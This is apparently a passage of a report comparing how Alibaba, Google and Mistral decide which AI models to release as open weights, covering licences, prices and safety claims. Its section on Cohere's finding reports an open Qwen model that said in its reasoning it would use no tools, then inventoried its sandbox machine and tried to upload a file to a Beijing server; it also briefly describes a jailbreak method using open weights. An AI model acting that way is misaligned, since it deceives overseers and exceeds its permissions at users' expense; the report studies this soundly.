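The most valuable of those features is probably vision. The hosted model accepts images and video, while the download handles only text. On Arena, a site where people vote on answers from different models, Qwen3.8-Max placed fifth for text but second for vision, with 1,301 points against 1,315 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Alibaba therefore withheld the ability in which the fewest rivals matched it. This resembles the damaged goods described in section 2, since Alibaba already had the better version.

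The downloadable version also reasons before every answer, and users cannot turn this off. They can choose among three levels of effort, but even a simple request, such as sorting an email into a folder, produces reasoning that takes time and computing power. The hosted version can answer without reasoning first and has built-in tools.

The open version's shorter context length is only a default. Alibaba's hosted model accepts a million tokens by default, while the download accepts 262,144 but can be extended to 1,010,000 by whoever runs it. Customers of a third-party host get the limit that the host has set. Vercel, which sells access to the open version, offers 262,100 tokens, about a quarter of what Alibaba's own customers get.

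Few people can run the model themselves. Its 2.4 trillion weights need well over a terabyte of graphics memory even when compressed, according to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released*, and a single server doesn't have that much. On 14 August, Alibaba published Qwen3.8-27B for everyone else. It reads images and can run on a consumer machine. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* ranked it third among all open-weight models at the time, which was unusually high for its size.

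| | Qwen3.8-Max on Alibaba's API | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B download | Qwen3.8-27B download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image input | Yes | No | Yes |
| Where it runs | Alibaba's servers | A cluster of servers, or a third-party host | A good home computer |
| Cost of the model | About $6 per million output tokens | Free, apart from the licence conditions | Free |
| Limits on commercial use | Alibaba's terms of service | Conditions for large businesses and some competitors | None beyond Apache 2.0's notices |

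The licence is the other restriction. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that businesses with more than $20 million in monthly revenue or 100 million users must credit the model, much as Moonshot's K2 licence required in 2025. The commercially important condition has a threshold of $50 million in revenue over any 12 months. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* (2026) reports that this condition covers companies that host models for others or sell AI work assistants, including coding assistants.

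Those are the two businesses in which Alibaba earns money from Qwen. A large cloud company that hosted the downloaded model would compete with Alibaba Cloud, while the maker of a coding assistant would compete with QwenWork or with Qoder, Alibaba's programming tool. A car manufacturer with far higher revenue could use the model in its factories under much lighter terms, because it competes in neither business. Moonshot's licence for K3 has a lower threshold, so it restricts more hosts, but it applies only to hosts, while Alibaba's also covers makers of competing assistants.

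Forkast called the release "a calculated exercise in platform capture" and contrasted its licence with the Apache 2.0 licence of earlier Qwen models. This slightly overstates the change, because Alibaba had sometimes published models under its own licence before. The commercial reading fits the terms well, since an ordinary safety concern would not lead a company to exempt car makers and restrict software companies. Forkast also reported that Alibaba's shares rose 7% in Hong Kong after the release, which suggests investors did not think the company was wasting a valuable asset, though other news could have moved the price too.

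### Cohere's finding about an open Qwen model

Alibaba kept releasing the weights of smaller models after August, including Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which according to Willison also previewed Qwen4's architecture. On 26 October the Canadian AI company Cohere published a finding about this model that started an argument over how far companies can trust open weights.

Cohere had been running the model in a sandbox, a sealed test environment with no internet connection. It asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools, then took an inventory of the machine it was running on and tried to upload a test file to an Alibaba Cloud storage server in Beijing. The sandbox blocked the upload, but on a developer's laptop the request could have reached the server, as The Standard's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing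 server in test* reported.

Cohere found this in fewer than one in 100,000 of the model's actions. A single user would rarely encounter it, but there could be up to 100 attempts a week on a service handling ten million actions in that time. Cohere suggested that the behaviour was either left over from training or deliberately built in so that the model could contact Alibaba, and said that nobody outside the laboratory that trained the model could tell which, according to The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload*.

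Outside researchers mostly favoured the innocent explanation. Alibaba has probably trained the model on thousands of practice tasks run on its own machines. If many of those tasks involved saving files to Alibaba's servers in China, the model could learn to save files there by default, as critics argued in The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*. They also objected to a follow-up test in which Cohere gave the model the beginning of a network command and let it fill in the address. Some of the addresses it produced belonged to Alibaba, but the test steered the model towards such answers, so it shows little about how often the model would try an upload unprompted. Cohere replied that the original attempt had happened without such help and published the raw records so that others could check.

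Cohere sells its own models to governments and businesses that want to avoid depending on foreign suppliers, so it benefits when customers distrust free Chinese models. But its records are public, and its critics disputed what the behaviour meant more than whether it had occurred. Alibaba was not available for comment when Reuters first reported the finding, and neither Cohere's post nor TechCrunch's report included a reply from Alibaba.

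The finding weakens one argument for open weights, that a company can keep its data in-house by running a model itself. That holds for a model that only produces text, but an agent can also issue commands, so the company has to control network connections as well. The finding is still a poor argument for closed models, because a customer of Alibaba's API sends its requests to Alibaba, and an agent running on a hosted model can issue the same commands on the customer's machine. The main advantage of a closed model here is that Alibaba could correct it for every customer at once.

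### Qwen4-Max

Three weeks later Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max. It has as many weights as Qwen3.8-Max but uses only 71 billion of them at each step, a quarter fewer, which makes it cheaper to run. It reads text, images and video and accepts a million tokens. Developers can use it only through Alibaba's services, and TecAdmin notes that Alibaba doesn't offer fine-tuning for it in any region. Customers who want to train a large Qwen model on their own examples therefore have to use the August download.

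Alibaba lowered its price, although closing a model usually lets its developer charge more. Qwen4-Max costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, and the output price is 40% lower than Qwen3.7-Max's in May. The new model also uses fewer tokens. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis found that an average task in its tests cost $3.27 with Qwen4-Max and $10.02 with Qwen3.8-Max, according to ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta su nuevo modelo de IA, Qwen4-Max* (2026). In Alibaba's own test of professional work, the cost per task fell similarly, from $4.43 to $1.67.

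These prices fit the rule that free models limit what a flagship can cost. Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro twelve days before the launch, and Qwen4-Max had no clear lead over it. In Alibaba's charts, Qwen4-Max was almost level with K3.1 Pro on one coding test and far behind it on another. Customers could still switch to K3.1 Pro, even though Alibaba could keep other companies from hosting Qwen4-Max.

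### The safety measures

Alibaba emphasized safety in the launch. It kept cybersecurity training data on finding and fixing software flaws and removed material meant to improve attacks. When training the model to write software, it tested the code for security as well as correct function, to make common weaknesses less likely. It also added safety datasets and further training after the main run to address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to *Alibaba says Qwen4-Max cuts task costs by 60%, boosts cyber safeguards* (Singh, 2026).

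The evidence that these measures worked comes from Alibaba, whose internal experts concluded that the model had become substantially better at cyber defence and significantly safer against offensive use. According to Kiến Thức's *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max*, a Vietnamese report, internal evaluations also found no evidence that the model would significantly help users with dangerous tasks. At launch Alibaba had not published a technical report or model card from which outsiders could judge these tests. SemiAnalysis, a research firm cited in the same report, found in October that leading Chinese developers had published safety results for only 3.6% of 857 released models, so Alibaba disclosed more than usual, but still very little.

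Removing attack data from training matters most for an open model, because anyone with the weights can undo its other safeguards. So the data filtering doesn't explain why Alibaba withheld the weights. If it worked as Alibaba described, it made releasing them somewhat safer.

### Whether Alibaba gave a reason

Alibaba's press release for Qwen4-Max, quoted by TecAdmin, said that "open-weight, smaller-scale models" from the series would follow soon. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times noted that the flagship was not open and mentioned no explanation from the company. Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model* suggested that the arrangement would let Alibaba keep its flagship to itself and still maintain its open platform, but that was the newspaper's own interpretation.

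The timing makes a safety motive plausible. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba's new safeguards came after a series of incidents that had raised concern about the cybersecurity risks of open-weight models, and Cohere's finding had put Qwen itself in the news. But safety would have been an easy and respectable reason to announce, and the accounts of the launch do not mention Alibaba giving it. Moonshot faced the same concerns, removed attack data from K3.1 Pro and then published the weights. Alibaba also said that its model gave no significant help with dangerous tasks, which makes the closure harder to explain by danger alone.

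A commercial motive is at least as plausible, but the theory from section 2 does not fit the decision neatly. Under that theory, a company closes its next flagship after regaining a clear lead over the best free model, and Alibaba had not done so. Two other considerations may have mattered more. Alibaba could not withdraw the August weights, so developers who wanted a large open Qwen model already had one, and publishing a better one would have attracted fewer new users than the first release did. It would also have given away the advantage Qwen4-Max had over its free predecessor. On one test of agents, Alibaba measured 46.7 for the new model and 27.9 for the old one.

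Alibaba may also have closed Qwen4-Max to protect its hosting revenue. The model is cheap to run, so Alibaba can earn a margin even at a low price, as long as customers have to buy from Alibaba. If it published the weights, a licence like the one from August could restrain large hosts, but hosts below the revenue threshold could undercut Alibaba. This would be a reason to close an efficient model even without much of a lead in quality. Alibaba has not confirmed this explanation, which is inferred from the prices and the licence.

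### The smaller Qwen4 models

Alibaba partly kept its promise of smaller models eighteen days after the launch. On 4 December it published Qwen4-35B-A3B under Apache 2.0, as TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reported. The model accepts images and video, handles more than a million tokens without any extension, and lets users turn reasoning off. Alibaba had left these features out of the much larger model it opened in August. Including them here shows how little it needs to withhold from a model that doesn't compete with its flagship.

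The new model is also better than the free small models it replaces. Alibaba claimed that it beat Qwen3.8-27B on most tests and matched the larger Qwen3.8-Flash in some abilities, according to *阿里开源 Qwen4-35B-A3B 模型* on ITHome. A compressed version can run on a single graphics card. Companies can use it for long documents or to search their own records without paying Alibaba or facing the limits that the August licence set for hosts and makers of assistants.

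Qwen4-35B-A3B was the first Qwen4 model with open weights, and the Qwen team said more would follow, according to *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model* (Faisal, 2026). Alibaba had promised only smaller models, so as of 4 December 2026 the most capable Qwen model anyone could download was still the text-only version of Qwen3.8-Max.

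## Google: open Gemma and closed Gemini

Google has been more consistent than Alibaba. It has published the weights of its small Gemma models since February 2024 and has never published those of a Gemini flagship. Google builds Gemma with research and technology from Gemini, so people who download Gemma get some of the benefit of that work in a model that fits on one machine.

### From 2 billion weights to 31 billion

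Google came late to open language models. In 2023 a senior Google engineer wrote in a leaked memo that open alternatives such as Meta's Llama were "quietly eating our lunch", as Tech Brew's *Is Google rethinking its open-source AI strategy with Gemma?* recalled a year later. The memo was one employee's opinion and doesn't show why Google's managers later approved Gemma.

Google released the first Gemma models, with 2 billion and 7 billion weights, on 21 February 2024. They handled only text, at first only in English, while Gemini also took in images and audio and worked in many languages. Kahn (2024), in *Google unveils new family of open-source AI models called Gemma*, estimated that the largest Gemini might have a trillion weights or more. But Google also kept Gemini Nano closed, although this model for phones had only 1.8 billion weights, fewer than either Gemma.

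A second generation followed in 2024 and a third in March 2025, with up to 27 billion weights. Google promoted Gemma 3 as the best model that could run on a single accelerator, a chip used for AI in data centres (Fortune, 2025). Google published Gemma 4 in four sizes on 2 April 2026 and added a fifth, aimed at laptops, in June (Lacombe and Martins, *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*, 2026). The table draws on the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) by Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. The scores are for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science on which the largest Gemma 3 scored 42.4%.

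| Model | Memory for the weights, full and compressed | Intended hardware | Input besides text | Science score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 4.6 GB, 0.8 GB | Phones and small devices | Images, audio | 43.4% |
| E4B | 9 GB, 2.3 GB | Phones and small devices | Images, audio | 58.6% |
| 12B | 24 GB, 7.7 GB | Laptops | Images, audio | 78.8% |
| 26B-A4B | 52 GB, 16.2 GB | A computer with a good graphics card | Images | 82.3% |
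| 31B | 64 GB, 19.2 GB | A computer with a good graphics card | Images | 84.3% |

On many tests the smallest Gemma 4 roughly matches the largest Gemma 3. Part of the gain comes from a new mode in which the model reasons before answering. The names E2B and E4B also understate the models' size, because they count only the 2.3 and 4.5 billion "effective" weights out of totals of 5 and 8 billion. The memory figures appear to cover only the effective weights too.

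In jeffmcjunkin's thread *Google releases Gemma 4 open models* on the forum Hacker News, early users reported how the models ran on ordinary machines. On one graphics card with 24 GB of memory, 26B-A4B produced about 150 tokens a second, while 31B produced only about 5 because it uses all of its weights at each step. Another user ran E4B on a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer that Google had named as suitable, and waited more than twelve minutes for a chicken recipe.

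The largest Gemma model has grown slowly, from 7 billion weights to 27 billion and then 31 billion, while other developers' open models have grown much faster. In June 2026, Google's list of the leading open models on Arena ranked seven above Gemma 4 31B, each with at least 744 billion weights. Those models use only 32 to 49 billion of their weights for each token, so they do somewhat more arithmetic per token than Gemma does. Gemma's advantage is that it needs less memory, so it can run on one machine while the others need several.

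Google has since published specialised models based on Gemma 4. Google's *Introducing MedGemma 2* presents a medical model in two sizes, and hospitals can run it where they keep their patient records. ETV Bharat's *Google Introduces CellGemma, A Specialised Open AI Model For Predicting Cellular Responses* (2026) describes a model released on 1 December that predicts how human cells react to drugs. Google built it on E4B and trained it on more than 564 million cell states. A laboratory can run it on a single workstation graphics card. As of early December 2026, the largest model in the main Gemma line still had 31 billion weights.

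### From Google's own terms to Apache 2.0

Until 2026, Google released Gemma under its own terms. Anyone could use the models commercially, modify them and redistribute them, but had to agree to avoid harmful uses. Google called Gemma "open" rather than "open source" because open-source licences don't restrict how people use software. Google's *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024) argued that existing open-source ideas could not always be applied directly to AI.

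Two years later, Google adopted an ordinary open-source licence, Apache 2.0, for Gemma 4. Its launch announcement, *Gemma 4*, presented the change as a response to developer feedback. Competition may also have mattered. Alibaba was already publishing small Qwen models under Apache 2.0, and Constellation Research's *Google launches Gemma 4 open-source LLM family* noted that the United States was behind China in open models.

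The change mainly helped companies that wanted to build products on Gemma. Under the old terms, a company had to accept Google's list of forbidden uses and have its lawyers study a document that applied only to Google's models. Most corporate lawyers already know Apache 2.0. Large cloud companies gained less, because Google had never excluded them. Kahn contrasted this with Meta's licence for Llama 2, which excluded Meta's biggest competitors. Google also has not set a revenue limit for Gemma like those of Alibaba, Mistral and Moonshot, probably because a small model that runs on one machine would bring in little hosting revenue.

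Google gave up its contractual ban on misuse, which it had presented in 2024 as part of its responsible approach. It probably lost little protection, since a licence restrains only people who intend to obey it.

### Why Google says it opens Gemma

Tris Warkentin, a product director at Google DeepMind, told Kahn in 2024 that programmers often used open and closed models in the same application. They paid for the expensive closed model only when they needed its extra abilities, such as describing an image. These applications work better when the models and data are on the same cloud platform, because moving data between clouds causes delays and errors. Google hoped that offering both kinds of model would persuade customers to build entirely on Google Cloud.

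If programmers were already sending their easy tasks to someone else's open model, Gemma took little revenue from Gemini. It gave Google a chance to host the easy tasks as well as the hard ones. The 2026 launch announcement similarly suggested that developers run Gemma on their own machines for offline work and move to Google Cloud for larger workloads. It also said that the Gemma models "complement" Gemini, but the economic theory of complements from section 2 applies more directly to Google's cloud services.

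Google also makes products that can run small models, including the Android operating system, Pixel phones and the Chrome browser. Its developer documentation lists Pixel and Chrome among the places the smallest Gemma models can run. Android developers could use Gemma 4 to prepare apps for Gemini Nano 4, Google's next closed model for phones. When someone asked on Hacker News why Google released Gemma when it could concentrate on Gemini and its cloud, a member of the Gemma team answered only by describing the many models that support Android.

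### Why Gemma stays small

Google says it chose Gemma 4's sizes so that the models run well on particular hardware, from phones to a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre accelerator whose 80 GB of memory can hold the 31B model uncompressed. The Gemma team member gave a looser account on Hacker News, saying that the team weighs how good it can make a model of a given size against how good the model must be for people to want it.

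Hardware explains why Google makes small models but not why it stops at 31 billion weights. Several users in the thread asked for models of 60 to 200 billion weights, because some desktop computers now have 128 GB of memory. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B-A10B were already available for those machines. A Gemma of that size could have competed with Google's cheaper Gemini models for paying customers. That would be a commercial reason not to publish one, but Google has not given it.

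Google may have trained such a model. Before the launch, AI Productivity's *Google's Gemma 4 Spotted Testing on Arena* reported that Google planned a version with 120 billion weights. A Hugging Face user later wrote that Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior AI researchers, had mentioned a Gemma 4 model with 124 billion weights in a public post. The user said the mention soon disappeared and Google called it a mistake. The user also argued that 26B-A4B must be a cut-down copy of the missing model, because its files describe 128 "experts", groups of weights that the model chooses among at each step. That argument is weak because the technical report lists separate pre-training for 26B-A4B on 6,144 of Google's chips.

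The two reports make it fairly plausible that a larger model existed. If Google had compressed it as much as the 31B model, a model with 124 billion weights would have taken up about 77 GB, so it would have run on those users' machines. But Google has not confirmed that it withheld such a model, let alone said why. One person on Hacker News asked whether it had been "too good or not good enough". If it was too good, Google could have worried about misuse or lost Gemini sales.

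### Safety testing

Google's safety statements concern whether a particular Gemma model is fit to release. In 2024 it said it released models only when the benefits were significant and the risk of misuse was low or could be reduced. It held Gemma to a higher standard than its closed models because developers have fewer ways to limit misuse of open models. The tests covered help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself and keeps running without human help. Google also had people try to get past the model's safeguards.

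In the Gemma 4 report, Google wrote that the models undergo "the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini models". That is a weaker claim than the one from 2024, though the testing may not have become weaker. The report describes tests for child sexual abuse material, dangerous instructions, sexual content, hate speech and harassment. Google tested the models without separate safety filters, as anyone with the weights could run them, and found few violations in models of any size. The report gives no results for weapons or cyberattacks, so outsiders cannot use it to check the most serious risks. It also doesn't show how Gemma 4 behaves after someone has fine-tuned away its refusals.

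Google says it filtered personal and other sensitive information out of the training data, but it does not describe removing a whole field of knowledge, as Moonshot did with cybersecurity. In the report, Google also names no size or ability that it withheld for safety. The two largest models cannot process audio but the smaller ones can, so safety is probably not the reason. Google said in 2024 that it would consider staged releases and API access for future models, which would let it hold a model back if tests went badly. It has not publicly said that any Gemma model has failed such tests.

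That record is weak evidence about how strict Google would be. A model with 31 billion weights can do much less than a flagship, so one would expect it to pass most tests for extreme dangers. Google's handling of a large Gemma with worrying results would show more about its priorities, but Google has never described such a model.

Releasing the weights of a small model related to a closed one could also help attackers get past the closed model's safeguards. Kahn described 2023 research in which a Carnegie Mellon University team used an open model's weights to generate prompts that got past that model's safeguards. Many of these prompts also worked on closed models. Kahn suggested that this might be easier when the two models share features, as Gemma and Gemini do. If so, each Gemma release could slightly weaken Gemini's protection, even if Gemma itself were harmless.

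### Why Google's policy has held

Alphabet, Google's parent company, earns most of its revenue from advertising, much of it on search pages, so Google can afford to give Gemma away without earning anything from it directly. Income from other businesses can pay for open models, but it doesn't determine which models a company opens. Meta also earns most of its revenue from advertising, and Alibaba earns money from e-commerce and cloud computing, yet both have changed their policy on flagships.

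Google's cloud business gives it a strong reason to keep Gemini closed, since Amazon and Microsoft could host the model too if its weights were open. Alibaba has the same incentive, and its policy since November 2026 looks much like Google's. But Google has had a clearer lead with Gemini than Alibaba had in August, and it has not needed an open flagship to attract developers. People had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times by April 2026, and *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) announced one billion downloads in August. These figures overstate the number of users, since one person can download a model many times, but they show that the smaller models are popular.

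The clearest difference between Google and the other two companies is Android, because neither Alibaba nor Meta controls a phone operating system as widely used. Google needs good small models for phones regardless of what happens with frontier models, and outside developers can make those small models more useful by writing apps for them. The weights of a phone model are also harder to keep secret, because they have to be stored on the customer's device. Google therefore has lasting reasons to publish small models, and these reasons do not apply to Gemini.

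Gemma's quality at launch also fits the prediction in section 2 that a company's free models will stay about level with its rivals' best free ones, at least among models of similar size. In a comparison that a Hacker News user compiled from the developers' own figures, Gemma 4 31B scored 84.3% on the science test and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B scored 85.5%, while Gemma rated higher on competitive programming problems. Alibaba has since opened two stronger models of about that size, so if the theory is right, Google should respond with a better Gemma.

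## Mistral: from a closed flagship to licences with revenue limits

Google's other businesses pay for Gemma, but Mistral AI has much less other income. Former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded the company in May 2023, and it sells models and related services. By the reasoning in section 2, such a company should keep its best model closed while it is better than the free ones, and should try to limit hosting if it opens that model. Mistral kept its first flagship closed in 2024. Since December 2025 it has published the weights of every new flagship, but the licences for the last two reserve some customers for Mistral.

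| Date | Flagship | Number of weights | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Mistral Large | Not disclosed | Closed |
| 24 July 2024 | Large 2 | 123 billion | Open weights for research only |
| 7 May 2025 | Medium 3 | Not disclosed | Closed, but customers could install it on their own machines |
| 2 December 2025 | Large 3 | 675 billion, 41 billion used at each step | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |
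| 28 April 2026 | Medium 3.5 | 128 billion | Open weights, with a limit on company revenue |
| 6 October 2026 | Large 4 | About 1.05 trillion, 52 billion used at each step | API preview, then open weights on 29 October with a condition for hosts |

### The restricted models of 2024

Mistral published its early models, including Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, under Apache 2.0, but it did not publish Mistral Large. According to *Mistral Large*, a summary on the DAIR.AI Academy website, the company presented the model as second only to OpenAI's GPT-4 among models available through an API. If that was right, customers had nothing comparable to download, and Mistral would have lost a lot of revenue by releasing the model's weights.

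Mistral published the weights of Large 2 in July 2024, but businesses needed a separate licence to use them. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 2.0* (2024) lists the memory needed to run the model as 75 to 297 gigabytes, depending on compression. Many companies had machines that could run it, so the licence was their main obstacle.

Mistral used the research licence for small models as well as large ones. As of October 2025, Mistral AI's *Model weights* listed Mixtral 8x22B under Apache 2.0 and the much smaller Ministral 8B under the research licence. A model small enough to run on a phone or in a car can still be worth money to the manufacturer.

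Mistral had explained its reasons in May 2024, when it released Codestral, a model for writing code, under a new "non-production" licence. Mistral AI (2024) wrote that other companies were building "high-margin products" with its models, and that this "sometimes fails to contribute to our success, research, and independence." The company also called openness a safeguard for transparency and accused established companies of using the debate about openness to protect their position. It did not mention safety as a reason for the licence.

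The new licence allowed testing and research but not commercial supply. In *License*, a discussion on Hugging Face, mrfakename asked whether Mistral might switch to an open-source licence. Someone replied with the terms, which forbade people to supply the model commercially even free of charge, whether through a hosted service or "behind a software layer", and advised people to stay away from the models. Mistral was protecting itself from third-party hosts and from companies that sold products built on its work, but it lost some goodwill among developers.

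### A closed model on the customer's own machines

Mistral did not publish the weights of Medium 3, which it launched in May 2025. Unusually for a closed model, paying customers could install it on any cloud or on their own machines if they had at least four graphics processors. Willison (2025), in *Medium is the new large*, found this more interesting than the low price. Mistral claimed scores similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o and charged $0.40 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens, against $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o.

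A hospital that installed Medium 3 could keep patient records in the building, as it could with an open-weight model. But it still needed a contract with Mistral, and no other company could offer the same model for less.

Mistral gave no safety reason for keeping Medium 3 closed, and safety is unlikely to have been a motive, because Mistral was willing to put the model on customers' machines. A contract gives a developer some control, since it can choose its customers and sue any that leak the weights, but a company worried mainly about losing control of a model would probably keep it on its own servers.

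Mistral also hinted in the Medium 3 announcement that a larger, open model would follow within weeks. It said that Medium 3 was already "resoundingly better" than leading open models such as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Mistral left DeepSeek's R1, which had been free to download since January, out of that comparison. Large 3, the open model that replaced Large 2, appeared almost seven months after the announcement.

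### How Mistral earns money from a free model

Large 3 was the first Mistral flagship that any company could use commercially without paying. Mistral AI trained it on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, and released it and nine small models under the Apache 2.0 licence in December 2025.

Mistral also sold API access, private installations of its models and AI Studio, a platform on which companies build and monitor AI applications. It also sent engineers to work with customers. According to the technology site VentureBeat, when a general model fails at a customer's task, these engineers study the problem, create training data and fine-tune a smaller model. Mistral's public-sector customers included the French army, France's job agency and the government of Luxembourg. Companies in finance, healthcare and defence have similar reasons to keep their data in-house.

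Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist and a co-founder, told VentureBeat that a small model, of 14 or 24 billion weights, could do the job in more than 90% of cases, especially after fine-tuning. If he was right, Mistral lost few sales by giving away a model with 675 billion weights, because most customers would pay for help with a much smaller one. Lample had an interest in saying so, since Mistral's strength was in small models.

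Open weights can also help to sell the services. A bank can test Large 3 on confidential loan files before signing a contract, and see how much fine-tuning improves the results. If it then wants help, it can hire Mistral, which knows the model best. Publishing the weights also reassures customers that they won't lose the model. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Reuters in October 2026 that users keep their access even if the developer changes its policies or services, according to Arab48's *نموذج ذكاء اصطناعي أوروبي بتريليون معامل يدخل مرحلة الإتاحة المفتوحة* (2026). Mistral retired Large 2 from its API in March 2025, eight months after launching it, but downloaded copies still work.

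Mistral also had less to lose than a leading company. Lample said in the same interview that Large 3 was "a little bit behind" the closed models, and VentureBeat described DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen as its main open competitors. Customers could already get strong models for free, so Mistral could not have charged much for a closed Large 3. It had more to lose in 2024, when it claimed second place among API models. This fits Habibi's finding that a developer's lead over the best open model predicts whether it will keep its own model closed.

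A customer with free weights can hire someone else to install and adapt them. Apache 2.0 does not prevent this, and Mistral had complained about a similar problem in 2024. VentureBeat also reported that Mistral's revenue was modest for a company valued at nearly $14 billion. In September 2026 Mistral raised another €3 billion at a valuation above €21 billion, in a round led by Samsung, according to News.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Investors' money has helped to pay for the open releases, so the releases do not yet prove that income from services can cover the cost of training large models.

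### The revenue limit

In March 2026 Mistral was still using Apache 2.0 for its smaller models, as Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026) shows. Six weeks later it released Medium 3.5 under its modified MIT licence. The Decoder called this a break with the licensing of Large 3 and Small 4. Mistral had already used the modified licence in 2025 for Devstral 2, a coding model, but Medium 3.5 was the first flagship released under it.

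Mistral AI's model card, *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B*, mentions "exceptions for companies with large revenue" but gives no figure. The limit is probably $20 million a month, the figure in the Devstral 2 licence (see section 1). A company above the limit needs a commercial licence even to test the model privately, and Mistral AI may refuse to grant one "at its sole discretion".

Since the limit depends on revenue in the preceding month, a company can gain and lose its rights during the year. A retailer that usually takes in $15 million a month but $25 million in December would have to stop using the model in January. The licence also doesn't explain how to count the revenue of a ministry or a public hospital, which matters because Mistral has many public customers.

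Large cloud companies are one obvious target of the clause, since they could otherwise host Medium 3.5 alongside Mistral's own service. In August 2026, Hugging Face listed no hosts for Medium 3.5, although people had downloaded it about 91,000 times in the previous month. The clause also covers large banks and manufacturers that only want the model for their own staff, which are the companies to which Mistral sells private installation.

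A bank with revenue above the licence's limit needed Mistral's agreement to install the closed Medium 3 in May 2025, and it still needed that agreement to install the open model in April 2026. Students, researchers and smaller companies, however, could now download a Mistral flagship and build a business on it. Because Mistral now restricted use through the licence instead of withholding the weights, it gave up only the customers who would have paid least.

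Mistral also charged more. Medium 3.5 cost $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens, 3.75 times the prices of Medium 3 a year earlier. Part of the increase may reflect a better model that costs more to run, but Mistral could hardly have sustained it if other companies had been free to host the same weights. heise online's *Mistral AI* judged that the model was for customers who cared more about European control of their data, low API costs and running it themselves than about the best test scores. The model needed only four graphics processors, so a medium-sized company could run it. heise also reported that Mistral was borrowing $830 million for a data centre near Paris, which gave it another reason to want income from large customers.

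### Large 4 and its condition for hosts

Mistral put Large 4 on its API on 6 October 2026 and promised the weights for 27 October. Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) pointed out that the announcement used the term "open-weight" six times, but that three days later the company's documentation still listed both the weights and the licence as "Coming soon". The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 29 October, two days late. Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026) reported that three more weeks of training had raised the model's scores in coding and cyber defence.

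Mistral therefore delayed the release of the weights by 23 days, compared with Moonshot's twelve for Kimi K3.1 Pro. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*, named after the model's nickname, reported that the weights would follow after security tests. Mistral was also still training the model and was its only host in the meantime, so the delay helped with safety, quality and revenue.

Large 4 has a new licence, the Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License, another modified version of MIT. Companies may use the model commercially, fine-tune it and redistribute it, but they need a separate agreement with Mistral to offer the model itself as a service. According to Arab48, this condition does not apply to internal use or to products that build the model into a particular function. A law publisher could sell a research tool that runs on Large 4, but a cloud company could not sell plain API access to it without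 an agreement.

Mistral has replaced a limit based on a company's revenue with one based on how the company uses the model. Published accounts of the licence mention no revenue threshold, so a small host seems to need an agreement just as a large one does. Moonshot's licence, by contrast, exempts hosts with low revenue. A bank of any size can now install Mistral's best model without asking permission.

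Mistral does not seem to have explained the change, but the size of the model may be the reason. Every example in the Large 4 model card uses eight graphics processors, and few small companies would buy those for one model, so a revenue limit would have excluded many of the organisations able to run it. KultureGeek's *Mistral Large 4 devient téléchargeable, avec une licence encadrant les hébergeurs* described independence from the supplier as one of Mistral's main commercial arguments, particularly for banks, public administrations and industrial companies with confidential data. A revenue limit would have undermined that argument if those organisations had to ask Mistral for permission first.

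Owning the weights does not by itself make such a customer secure. menow.fr's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Large 4* noted that the customer still has to manage the servers, decide how long to keep data and control what agents may do. Mistral can charge for help with these tasks.

Clubic's *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra* gave the price of Large 4 as $0.68 per million input tokens and $2.09 per million output tokens, which made output 72% cheaper than with Medium 3.5. Large 4 is cheaper to run because it uses 52 billion weights at each step, 59% fewer than Medium 3.5, which uses all 128 billion. That reduction is smaller than the drop in price, and competition probably explains some of the difference. Mistral says Large 4 scores highest on the Intelligence Index among Western open-weight models, but its own model card shows Chinese open models ahead.

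Mistral sells access to some of those Chinese models. It began offering Z.ai's GLM 5.3 in August 2026, and its documentation now lists a DeepSeek model too. Mistral's licence for Large 4 prevents other companies from selling access to that flagship in the same way unless they reach an agreement.

### What Mistral has said about safety

Mistral's leaders have generally treated warnings about open models as a tactic of their competitors. The 2024 post on the non-production licence expressed that view, and Arthur Mensch, the chief executive and a co-founder, repeated it in October 2026. According to Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*, he dismissed as self-serving the warnings from executives at American AI companies that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Mensch also has a commercial interest, because Mistral markets itself as the open alternative to those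 companies.

For years Mistral left much of the safety work to its users. Its *Model weights* page said the downloadable models were "not tuned for safety" so that users could test and adjust moderation for their own purposes. Mistral took more responsibility with Large 4 because the model is good at finding flaws in software. It acknowledged that some people might use the model for real attacks and said it was adjusting the safeguards. By Mistral's own measurement, the model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, though fine-tuning can undo these refusals.

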